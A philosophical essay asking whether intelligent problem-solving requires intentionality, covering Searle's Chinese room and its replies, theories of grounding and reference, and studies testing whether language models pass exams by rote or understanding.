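In *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, Boden (1988) rejects Searle's claim that computer hardware obviously lacks the causal powers to produce mental processes. Searle had compared producing intentionality to photosynthesis, which may or may not be possible with something other than chlorophyll. *Boden's Reply*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that she finds the comparison misleading because we know how chlorophyll helps to make carbohydrates but have no idea how neurons produce intentionality. The cells of the eye, for example, seem to matter because they detect and transmit visual information, and electronic devices can do at least some of that.

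Her other argument, the English reply, is that the man must understand English to follow the rulebook, so there is some understanding in the room even though he doesn't understand Chinese. In *Weak Strong AI*, Chrisley uses this argument to defend the modest thesis that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding solely by running a program.

The obvious difficulty with the English reply is that the man could read English before anyone gave him the program. Searle argued that the program adds nothing to what the man already understands, and the reply doesn't show otherwise. A computer doesn't read its instructions in English either, so Boden needs something in the computer that corresponds to the man's grasp of the rules. She finds it in the fact that a program makes a machine carry out operations. She thinks this gives the program a "toehold in semantics", though the semantics is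 causal and doesn't yet involve referring to hamburgers.

A written program is different from a running one. Dennett remarked that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, even simple addition. David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with a recipe: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. Searle answers that symbols, as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program. Any other power belongs to the hardware, and according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

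Chalmers's parody shows that we can't get from "syntax is not enough" to "running the program is not enough" without a further step. But a recipe also needs the right ingredients, and following it with sand won't make a cake. Searle could reply that brains have the right ingredients for understanding and computers don't. Chalmers would then have to show that understanding, unlike a cake, depends only on organisation.

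On Boden's reply, the Euclid pupil in the examination has some understanding that is easy to overlook. She knows what "divide" and "keep the remainder" mean, and she couldn't carry out the method otherwise. But understanding the instructions doesn't include knowing what a common divisor is or why the method finds one. If a computer has something similar because its instructions make it divide, it understands the task only as well as the pupil does, or rather less well.

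### What if the machine formed its own rules?

Searle's man and the Euclid pupil both get their rules from somebody else. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that large language models differ from both in this respect. At the start of training, a model is like the man without his rulebook. It receives strings of symbols and produces others, and after each error the training procedure slightly changes the strengths of its connections. In the process, the model builds a map that nobody gave it, on which words with related meanings lie close together.

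Nonzero illustrates the map with animals, scoring each for deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and to the tiger √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3. So on this map a rattlesnake is more like a scorpion than like a tiger. A real model uses thousands of dimensions. Nonzero concludes that such a model connects words with meanings, while the man's rulebook only turns one string of meaningless symbols into another. For this reason, it considers Searle's argument dead.

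But Searle lets the rulebook contain any program. A trained language model is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. Somebody could print it out and give it to the man. His rulebook would then contain the map, and he still wouldn't know that one of the points on it stood for a tiger. Searle made a similar reply about neural networks in 1990. He imagined a gymnasium full of people who know no Chinese, each doing the job of a few nodes, and pointed out that one man could do the same computation step by step.

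The man could even do the training. He could start with random numbers, receive a score for each answer, and follow instructions for correcting the numbers. After an extremely long time, his answers would be excellent. He would have produced the rules for Chinese himself by following the rules for training, which he could do without understanding Chinese any better than before.

Learning changes where the method comes from. When the pupil uses Euclid's method, we can say that the understanding was Euclid's, and Block could say that each of his machine's puns belonged to a programmer. Nobody wrote a language model's rules, so we can't credit its programmers with understanding them. The people who wrote the training text understood what they were writing, but they didn't work out the rules either. Searle said that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people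 who program and use them. His claim about programmers is much less convincing for a trained network.

However, students can also form their own rules without understanding the subject. Benny worked out his rules for decimals by comparing his answers with the key, and those rules gave him .07 for .3 + .4. A network that adjusts itself to reduce its errors is more like Benny than the Euclid pupil, though it may find much better rules than he did. To know whether it has functional understanding, we have to find out what rules it formed and what it can do with them.

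Learning also doesn't settle whether the network's states mean anything. The three points on the animal map could equally stand for motorcycles, with scores for price and speed, and the distances between them would be the same. Nonzero anticipates the objection that such a map relates words only to other words, and answers that some models now have cameras and can recognise an apple. This is a version of what Searle called the robot reply, the argument that meaning comes from a system's connections with the world.

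## Must a problem-solver's states be about the problem?

A camera might give a language model states that are about apples. Whether the model needs such states to solve a problem about apples is a separate question. The general claim is that no intelligent problem-solving requires intentionality, which would mean the model doesn't need them. People who reject this claim often start their argument from what a problem is.

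### Problems as searches

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, described problem-solving as a search. The solver is in one state, wants to reach another, and has a set of moves that lead from state to state. Suppose you have a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap, and you want exactly four litres of water. You can fill a jug, empty it, or pour from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. If we write each state as the litres in the large jug followed by the litres in the small one, this works:

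(0, 0) → (5, 0) → (2, 3) → (2, 0) → (0, 2) → (5, 2) → (4, 3)

The moves lead to only sixteen different states, so a computer can try them all. Chess has far too many for that, so a program needs rules of thumb for choosing which moves to look at.

On this account the solver must represent the current state of the jugs and the goal, and be able to work out what a move would do before making it. Newell and Simon accepted this. In a lecture published in 1976, they proposed that intelligent action requires symbols, and that a symbol designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. A simpler argument is that two jugs and a tap are not a problem until somebody wants four litres, and wanting four litres is a state that is about something.

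A much cruder machine could get the four litres too. Suppose a motor makes random moves with real jugs, and a float in the large jug cuts the power if the water is at the four-litre mark at the end of a move. Sooner or later the machine will stop with four litres in the jug. Nothing in it stands for a future state, because it tries out its moves on the water itself. It does need the float, which someone could say represents the goal. Whether it does depends on what it takes to represent something.

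If the jugs held acid, or you had only one attempt, random pouring would be too risky. The solver would have to work out the result of each move beforehand, using stand-ins that change as the jugs would. This need to predict results is the best reason for thinking that intelligent problem-solving requires intentionality, since most interesting problems involve things that are out of reach or haven't happened yet. But the stand-ins might correspond to the jugs without being about them. The pairs of numbers above correspond just as well to two car parks, one with five spaces and one with three, if the attendant always moves cars from one to the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

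### Whose goal?

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Getting four litres is a success for the person who wanted four litres, but it doesn't matter to the machine with the float whether it stops at the mark or pours all night. If a problem needs someone to whom the outcome matters, the machine doesn't have a problem, so it can't be an example of solving one without intentionality.

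But Haugeland's remark is about caring, which is different from aboutness. A clerk who works out tile orders may not care whether the floors get tiled, but her calculations are still about floors. Haugeland could answer that the clerk cares about her wages and many other things, and that a being to whom nothing had ever mattered couldn't think about floors. That might be right, but it doesn't follow just from the fact that computers don't care.

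The philosopher Tim Crane has used goals to argue for a stronger conclusion, that there can be no program for artificial general intelligence. According to Kurier's *Kann KI denken?*, he argued in a debate with Simon Rippon at the Central European University in Vienna in January 2026 that a computer program always needs a defined goal, whereas general intelligence has none, because no single task captures it. Rippon answered that engineers no longer program such systems step by step. In reinforcement learning, he said, they train a system by giving it feedback on its attempts, and nobody has to define intelligence exactly as long as people can recognise intelligent behaviour.

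Feedback doesn't remove the goal, since somebody still has to decide which attempts to reward. But Crane's argument also has a gap. An ordinary computer has no particular task, since it runs whatever program you load into it, yet engineers can specify exactly what it has to do. Similarly, engineers might specify that a system should work on whatever problem the user describes, without listing the problems. Turning that specification into a working program may be very hard, but the lack of a single task doesn't show that it is impossible.

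Rippon also pointed out that much human intelligence works unconsciously. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires consciousness. But it doesn't settle whether intelligence requires aboutness, because unconscious states can be about things too, like the sleeping man's belief about Berlin.

### Natural selection and the calculator

Some things seem to solve problems without representing anything. Sweller, in *Mind over matter*, calls natural selection an intelligent system and judges it by its results. Industry can turn plants into meat only clumsily and at great expense, but evolution produced the mouse, a self-replicating factory of a few cubic centimetres that does it very well. Mutations occur at random, and those that help life to continue tend to stay. Evolution also reuses what it has already produced. Porcupines' spines, for example, evolved from fur. Sweller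 thinks people work in a similar way. We try what we know first, and when our knowledge gives us no reason to prefer one move to another, we pick one at random and see whether it works.

One reply is that natural selection never had a problem to solve. Before there were mice, nobody was looking for a way to turn plants into meat. We look at the mouse and describe a problem it would have solved. Sweller mentions that more than 99% of the species that ever existed are extinct, but natural selection didn't fail in those cases, because it wasn't trying to preserve them.

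This seems right about natural selection but less convincing about the mice. A mouse that loses too much heat in winter will die, whether or not anyone describes this as a problem. Fur protects it from the cold, and fur could evolve without anything representing the cold. So some problems exist independently of our descriptions, and some of those are solved without intentionality. It is much less clear that this is intelligent problem-solving. Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent with goals, and it isn't obvious that natural selection is an agent or has goals. It also takes many generations, so it can't help an individual mouse that is cold now.

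If you type 4 × 7 into a calculator, it displays 28, and the usual view is that "28" is about a number only because we read it that way. What the calculator's circuits compute also depends on how we read them. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high stands for "true", but "or" if high stands for "false", and the wiring doesn't determine which reading to use. But the multiplication problem is ours too, because the calculator had nothing to solve until somebody typed it in. We could say that a person solved the problem with a calculator, just as she might with a pencil, and her thoughts are certainly about something.

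Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, accepts that computing depends on interpretation. Computationalism is the hypothesis that cognition consists of computing functions. To explain a device's behaviour as multiplication, we have to interpret its first state as two numbers and its last as their product, and find a procedure inside it that would work on other numbers too. If we explain human thinking the same way, humans have no special connection with the world that computers lack. Dietrich concludes that both have intentionality, which will turn out to be "almost a commonplace".

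Dietrich argues only that people who accept computationalism have to accept this consequence, not that computationalism is true. They also have to accept that neither humans nor computers make decisions, in the ordinary sense of willfully choosing between alternatives. Someone who is sure that her thoughts are about things whether or not a theorist interprets them could take these consequences as a reason to reject computationalism.

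So the examples on both sides leave us needing to know what could make a machine's states about something.

### Cameras and causes

One answer is that a system's states come to be about things through contact with the world. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen, cooked or eaten one. The robot reply to Searle's Chinese room therefore puts the computer in a robot, with cameras to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. Searle answered that a camera would only supply more symbols. The man in the room would get a ticker tape of binary digits along with the Chinese characters, and he would not know that the digits came from a camera.

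According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor objected to this reply. He argued that a man shuffling papers inside a robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between its symbols and hamburgers, but it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. Fodor admitted that we don't know what the right one is. Tim Crane, who argued against Rippon in Vienna, had defended something close to the robot reply in his 1995 book *The Mechanical Mind*. Crane argued that if the man memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. He added that this concedes that thinking can't just be manipulating symbols.

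The float in the jug machine does well by this standard, because water at the four-litre mark causes it to cut the power. The calculator does badly, because fingers cause its states to change but the number 28 doesn't cause anything. This is also a problem for the theory, since people think about 28 without any causal contact with it.

A language model trained only on text has never had contact with a hamburger, but some of the people who wrote the text have. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such indirect contact can be enough for the model's states to be about hamburgers. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they have heard or read about it.

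They also deny that a camera would settle the matter. They imagine millions of people with brain implants that record everything they see, hear and do from birth. A network learns from these recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's experience. Its data are far richer than text, but it too has only recordings of other people's contact with the world.

Causal contact with something isn't enough to make a state about it, because smoke has causal contact with fire and isn't about fire in the way a thought is. A thought can also be wrong. If a state were about whatever causes it, a child's "dog" state that a fox sets off would be about anything that is a dog or a fox, and the child wouldn't have made a mistake.

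### Selection and training

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explained error by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, because hearts persisted by pumping blood. Similarly, an animal may have an inner alarm because such alarms helped its ancestors escape by going off when predators were near. If a shadow sets off the alarm, the alarm is still about predators, so it is false. It can even be false most of the time, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator.

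On Dretske's view, the float and the calculator get their functions from the people who designed them, so their aboutness is derived. An animal that learns from experience can acquire functions of its own. A language model is in between, because engineers decide how to train it but don't choose the inner states that training produces.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on human judgements. People rank several of its answers to a question by standards that include truthfulness, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model that says Canberra will generally do better than one that says Sydney. The states that led to "Canberra" persist because they carried information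 about Australia, and if they later produce a false answer, they have misrepresented something. The published version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires that any system's states stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reject the common objection that language models only predict the next word. They say it commits the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does. The objection also ignores the training that follows next-word prediction. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough for a system's states to be about something.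 For example, a network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the board because doing so helps it predict them.

The raters present a harder problem because they reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney". Perhaps the states it selects are about what raters will approve of. Benny did something like this when he changed his answers to fit the key. But pupils who get marks for agreeing with their teachers still learn about Australia, and they can be wrong about it even when the teacher agrees with them. The history of rewards alone doesn't seem to settle whether a model is more like Benny or these pupils.

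Wojciech Kryszak, a commenter on the post, asked how a language model differs from a controller that keeps a machine running steadily. Engineers adjust the controller until it works, and humans judge the success of both. One answer is that a system's states can be about something because of what humans did, without humans having to interpret them. For example, a dog bred and trained to find explosives has states that indicate explosives even when nobody is watching. This answer is reasonable, but it seems to apply to the controller too, which would mean that many simple devices have states that are about something. Some philosophers would accept that, and others would take it as a sign that the theory's requirements are too weak.

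If the theory is right, it is also awkward for the claim that intelligent problem-solving requires intentionality, because two systems could solve the same problems equally well when only one of them has states that are about anything. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy would behave just as he did, but because it had no history of learning or evolution, its states would have no functions and, on this theory, would be about nothing. The same would be true of a computer file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's, even though it would produce the same answer to every question.

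Such an accident is possible but will never happen. In practice, the only way to get a file like that is to train it or copy a trained one. Every capable solver might therefore acquire intentionality in the process of becoming capable, even though intentionality makes no difference to how the finished solver works.

### Places in a pattern

Perhaps a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. "Bachelor" is connected to "unmarried" and "male", and someone who never made those connections wouldn't mean what we mean by the word. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the standard objection in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

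For some subjects, symbols may get their meaning from their relations to one another alone. Piantadosi (2024) uses Church encoding, an idea from logic, to explain how meaning could arise in systems of vectors or symbols. In Church's version of arithmetic, the number three is the procedure of doing any given operation three times. Whatever behaves like three, in relation to everything that behaves like the other numbers, can serve as three. The calculator's state may therefore count as meaning 28, because there may be nothing more to being 28 than having the right relations to 4, 7 and the other numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow something similar for "and" and "or", whose meanings consist in how we reason with them.

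Shared structure is less useful for explaining how a state could be about apples, because the same pattern can fit more than one set of things, as with the animal map that could equally be a map of motorcycles. Researchers have found that language models arrange colour words in a way that resembles how the colours themselves are related. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this resemblance helps make the models' states about colours, but only together with causes and history, because anyone can find some mapping between two large enough collections. On this view, a language model's states might be about addition without being about apples.

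### Borrowed words

A person can refer to something she knows almost nothing about, because other people have already given it a name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts this to a friend, but Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel, yet his text is still about Peano, which is why it is false. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that spelled the same sentence, the tracks wouldn't be about anyone.

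Neither Luke nor the ants know Peano. The difference, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. So the fact that a language model receives only strings of symbols doesn't show that its words can't refer. The strings have histories, and a word's history can fix what it refers to even if whoever uses the word has no access to that history.

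They don't claim to have shown that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to our language community, and they find the common reasons for denying that it does unconvincing. One is that a speaker must intend to refer to Peano. If this means intending to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that a speaker intend to use the name as other people use it. This is harder to dismiss, but it won't help us decide whether models have intentionality, because an intention is already a state that is about something.

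By this standard, the calculator's "28" would count as one of our words, but so would "Peano" on a photocopied page, and nobody thinks the photocopier has a state about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish what a model's words refer to from whether the model itself refers to anything. Their argument makes it plausible that a model's answers are about the problem, but we still need one of the other theories to determine whether the states that produced those answers are about it too.

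### The intentional stance

Dennett thought the search for original intentionality was a mistake. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use physics, as when we predict that a dropped clock will fall. In the design stance, we use what the thing is for, which lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will do what makes sense given both. We routinely take this stance towards people, and it also works well for chess programs. For Dennett, if we can reliably predict what something does by taking the intentional stance, there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

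Dennett illustrated this with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner sends it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin is the same size. The machine goes into the same inner state for either coin. Accepting a quarter-balboa would be a mistake in New York, but it is correct in Panama once the owner is using the machine for quarter-balboas. Nothing inside the machine settles what its state is about. Dennett held that the same is true of us, except that our uses were determined by natural selection rather than by an owner.

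The design stance is all we need for a calculator. We can predict that it will answer 4 × 7 with 28 because we know that it multiplies, and it doesn't help to add that it believes the answer is 28. Nobody can predict a large language model's answers by working through its billions of weights, but we can often predict them by supposing that it knows the capital of Australia and wants to be helpful. On Dennett's view, we can say that the model has beliefs where those predictions hold up.

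On this view, intelligent problem-solvers almost automatically have intentionality, because the best way to predict a system that reaches its goals in many different situations is to ask what would help it reach them. But then intentionality comes with success and doesn't explain it, which won't satisfy anyone who thought that a solver succeeds because its states are about the problem. Block's machine is also a difficulty, since we could predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

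### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that language models lack meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller said that its messages would not have the meaning the castaways give them, because it had learned only from the form of the signals.

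They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. This was the testable part of the argument, and it has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and in their own version of the story the castaways may never notice the change. This doesn't show that the octopus means anything by "coconut", since on the original argument, a good answer isn't enough for meaning.

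Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the signals the octopus received came from people who had handled coconuts, and that with the right training history its states could be about coconuts. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examine several theories of representation, including causal, structural and functional ones, and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also think that a machine's words can refer because of their external connections. But according to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever hold that the standard theories are too closely modelled on humans to apply to machines without changes. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories are adequate.

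These defenders disagree with Bender and Koller about whether a system's states can be about something because of relations the system doesn't grasp. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they ask whether a system could learn that relation from form alone. The defenders think it is enough for the relation to coconuts to exist. Luke's text supports them on reference, since it refers to Peano even though Luke is about as wrong about him as he could be. But Luke also meant to tell his friend something, and the example doesn't show that his words would refer if he hadn't meant anything by them.

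Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that language can only produce concepts about grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents. On this view, an account in terms of causes and selection is one more description, and a description isn't a connection with anything. That is true, but a description can still be correct about how something works, as a description of digestion can be without digesting anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that the causes and the history themselves, rather than the paper describing them, connect a model's states with the world.

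*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states are about the world if this isn't evidence that it understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave understanding aside. But showing that the states are about the world is worthwhile in its own right, because the general claim concerns intentionality. The woman whose friend is writing a thesis on the Atiyah–Singer theorem has thoughts about the theorem without understanding it, and a machine might be similar.

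A problem-solver might also have states that are about something other than the problem we set. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the possibility that a model tracks features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. If so, a model that correctly answers a question about floor tiles might have no state that is about tiles. The Euclid pupil is a human example, since she can work out the 21 without thinking about tiles.

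## Do present AI systems pass exams as the rote student does?

When the Euclid pupil answers 21, an examiner can't tell whether she was thinking about tiles. He can only set more questions and see which she gets wrong. Researchers test AI models in much the same way. A right answer is good evidence of understanding only if the model was unlikely to get it by rote, so it matters which kinds of rote learning a test rules out.

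Suppose a pupil has practised finding the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105. If the examiner rewords the question but keeps the numbers, the pupil can pass by remembering the answer, 21, or by applying a memorised method. If the examiner changes the numbers, the remembered answer no longer helps, but the pupil can still pass by applying the method.

The examiner can also change the rules, for example by asking pupils to count in eights, using only the digits 0 to 7. Five and five then make 12, meaning one eight and two ones. A pupil who has only memorised ordinary addition will write 10. A pupil who understands what carrying is for can work out the right answer, though another might get it by having memorised a separate method for counting in eights. The examiner can also ask a question that has no answer, such as what is the largest square tile that will exactly cover a floor measuring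 252 by minus 105 centimetres. A pupil who applies the method without thinking about floors will probably say 21.

The student can memorise an explanation as well as a method, so explaining the method may not show that she understands it. Asking her to apply her explanation to something new is a better test. She can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but she might still solve it by combining known methods in a new way.

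| Test | Does it rule out memorised answers? | Does it rule out a memorised method? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same numbers | No | No |
| New numbers, or new questions of the same kind | Yes | No |
| Altered rules, or a question with no answer | Yes | Rules out the usual method, but not a more general one |
| Explain, then apply | Only if the application is new | Only if she has to work out that the method applies |
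| A problem nobody has solved | Yes | Not if old methods work in a new combination |

### New numbers in old questions

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Models may have been trained on these problems and their answers, so in 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a related test, adding one clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%.

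If a model scores lower when the numbers in the questions are changed, that suggests some of its original marks came from memory, but not that all of them did. A model that fell from 80% to 75% would still be solving three-quarters of the new versions by some method.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis allows for some questions being harder than others. A model that can't do one question may fail all 50 versions of it, and those failures reflect a single difficulty.

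They also compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that the new versions tend to contain larger ones. To see whether this affected the results, they scored each question by adding up the logarithms of its numbers. A question with 12 and 40 in it scores 1.08 + 1.60 = 2.68, and one with 112 and 340 scores 2.05 + 2.53 = 4.58. Once they allowed for this score, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. A small model called phi-2 did about as well on the new versions when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. Without the program, it seems to have set up the right calculation and then made arithmetic mistakes, as people do with long numbers. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were repeating patterns from their training.

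This weakens the original claim without refuting it. A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right could easily have got 76 or 84 on another hundred of the same kind, so with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect. Długosz and colleagues also didn't re-test the irrelevant clause. All 20 models are small and none is recent, so we can learn little from their results about the models people use now.

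### Questions with no answer

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four somewhat newer models on 4,473 questions, made by altering the same 100 problems in seven ways. The two stronger models still did well when the problems were reworded or had irrelevant sentences added. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the original problems right and about 97% after either change, on a score that gives more weight to heavily altered questions. The weaker gpt-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when irrelevant sentences were added. But these two changes kept the original numbers and answers, and the problems had been public for years, so a model could have passed by recognising them.

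Some of the other questions had no answer, either because they left out essential information or because they rested on an impossible premise. The models flagged missing information at least 92% of the time, but three of the four flagged impossible premises only 7–8% of the time. They typically completed the arithmetic and returned a number. The smallest model, phi4-mini, did worst on the original problems but flagged 47% of the impossible premises.

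This is fairly strong evidence that a model can do well at school arithmetic and still behave like the 13-year-olds who answered that the army needed "31 remainder 12" buses. But the instructions asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the models to give one, although they could still have pointed out missing information. One of the four models, gpt-4o-mini, also marked these answers, and Golsefid did not check its marking against human judgements. All four models are more than a year old.

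### Explaining a concept and then using it

An examiner can ask only a few questions about each topic. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the definition will reveal the mistake. If a machine can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, it might define them perfectly and still get the poems wrong.

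They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest possible set of questions, S, for which this holds:

if *f* is in F_h, and *f*(x) = *f*\*(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f*\*

So a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model whose interpretation is outside F_h could answer them all correctly and still have the wrong one. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this "potemkin" understanding, after the villages that were supposedly all façade, and concludes that an exam built for people is a valid test of a machine only if the machine errs as people do.

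This is slightly too strong, because an exam would also work on a machine with inhuman misunderstandings if the questions happened to expose those too. But nobody chose the questions for that purpose, so an examiner would need separate evidence that they achieve it. The general point still seems right. When the Euclid pupil explains why her method has to stop, the examiner doesn't check that she can tell which of two numbers is larger, because any person who could give that explanation could also do that, but he can't assume the same of a machine.

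To see whether models can define a concept without being able to apply it, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example to given requirements, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The material included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, games written by economics doctoral students, and posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

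After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of both the production and editing tasks. They also got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about judging examples wrong. The published failure rate for those questions is 55% because it is scaled so that guessing counts as 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

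In a further check, each model judged examples it had produced. GPT-4o scored 64% for self-contradiction on the same scale, compared with 3% for o3-mini and 4% for DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Self-contradiction as great as GPT-4o's is therefore not a general weakness of language models.

The experiment shows that a good definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept, but it doesn't show that only models fail this way. Physics students who can state Newton's third law often misapply it, and Max Wertheimer's pupils could reproduce a proof that they couldn't use. A definition isn't a reliable keystone for people either, so examiners also ask them to apply the concept. When Mancoridis and colleagues added such questions to the keystone, models that passed the longer test did only modestly better on further questions.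 The researchers judged whether people would make the same mistakes by looking through examples of the models' failures, rather than by setting the tasks to people who could define the concepts. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

### A model that ignored its instructions

In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They had further trained a language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments to predict what participants chose. It also did well on participants and tasks not included in its training. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur used the instructions that describe each task.

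In one of the experiments, participants learn which kinds of tree grow best in which garden, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions explaining this with one telling Centaur always to output J. They kept the record of what each participant had seen and chosen so far. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices badly. But Centaur predicted them better than psychologists' specialised models on all four tasks tested. On two of the four, it did so even when it was given only the sequence of choices, with no text.

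Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Nai Ding compared this kind of overfitting to a student memorising answers. Schoenfeld's pupils who circled the numbers and looked for a key word might be a closer comparison, because cues helped Centaur predict choices it hadn't seen before.

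The test is less damaging than it first appears. Centaur did significantly worse after every one of these changes than with the original instructions, so it was making some use of those instructions. A person could also work out much of the task from the remaining text, which says that a participant pressed J, got no points, and would have got 50 for planting the tree. In addition, Centaur was meant to predict what participants did. A participant who has already pressed I is plainly not following a rule always to press J, so a good predictor should discount the rule.

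Golsefid counted the opposite behaviour as a failure. Some of those test questions ended with an added instruction that conflicted with the problem, such as a supposed order from an administrator, and models lost marks if it threw them off. The score of o4-mini fell from 98% to 87%. Golsefid therefore treats resisting a misleading instruction as a success, while the other study treats it as a sign of not understanding. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but obedience to an odd instruction is a poor measure of understanding unless the task makes clear who is entitled to give instructions.

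### Would people do any better?

People fail altered questions too. Most adults who had practised the long water-jar recipe missed a solution that took a single subtraction, but nobody concludes that they didn't understand subtraction. It therefore seems unfair to treat a similar mistake by a machine as proof that it understands nothing.

How far this excuses a particular model depends on how people do on the same questions, but the studies by Golsefid, by Długosz and colleagues, and by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a better procedure, in which researchers would keep the questions private and give them to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The adults would have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine.

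That would be a great improvement, but it wouldn't quite settle whether a model has learned by rote, because a representative sample of adults includes people who learned by rote. A model that makes the same mistake as the pupils who answered "31 remainder 12" buses may be no worse than they are, but we doubt that those pupils understood the problem. It would be more useful to compare the model with people who have shown in some other way that they understand the subject. If they also overlook impossible premises, then overlooking one is poor evidence of rote learning. If they nearly always notice, then pointing out that other people fail too does little to defend the model.

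### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, does have a human comparison group. The puzzles are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning by trying things. This is an extreme version of altering the rules, since a player can't have memorised a method for a game whose rules she doesn't know, though she might still have a general method for working out rules.

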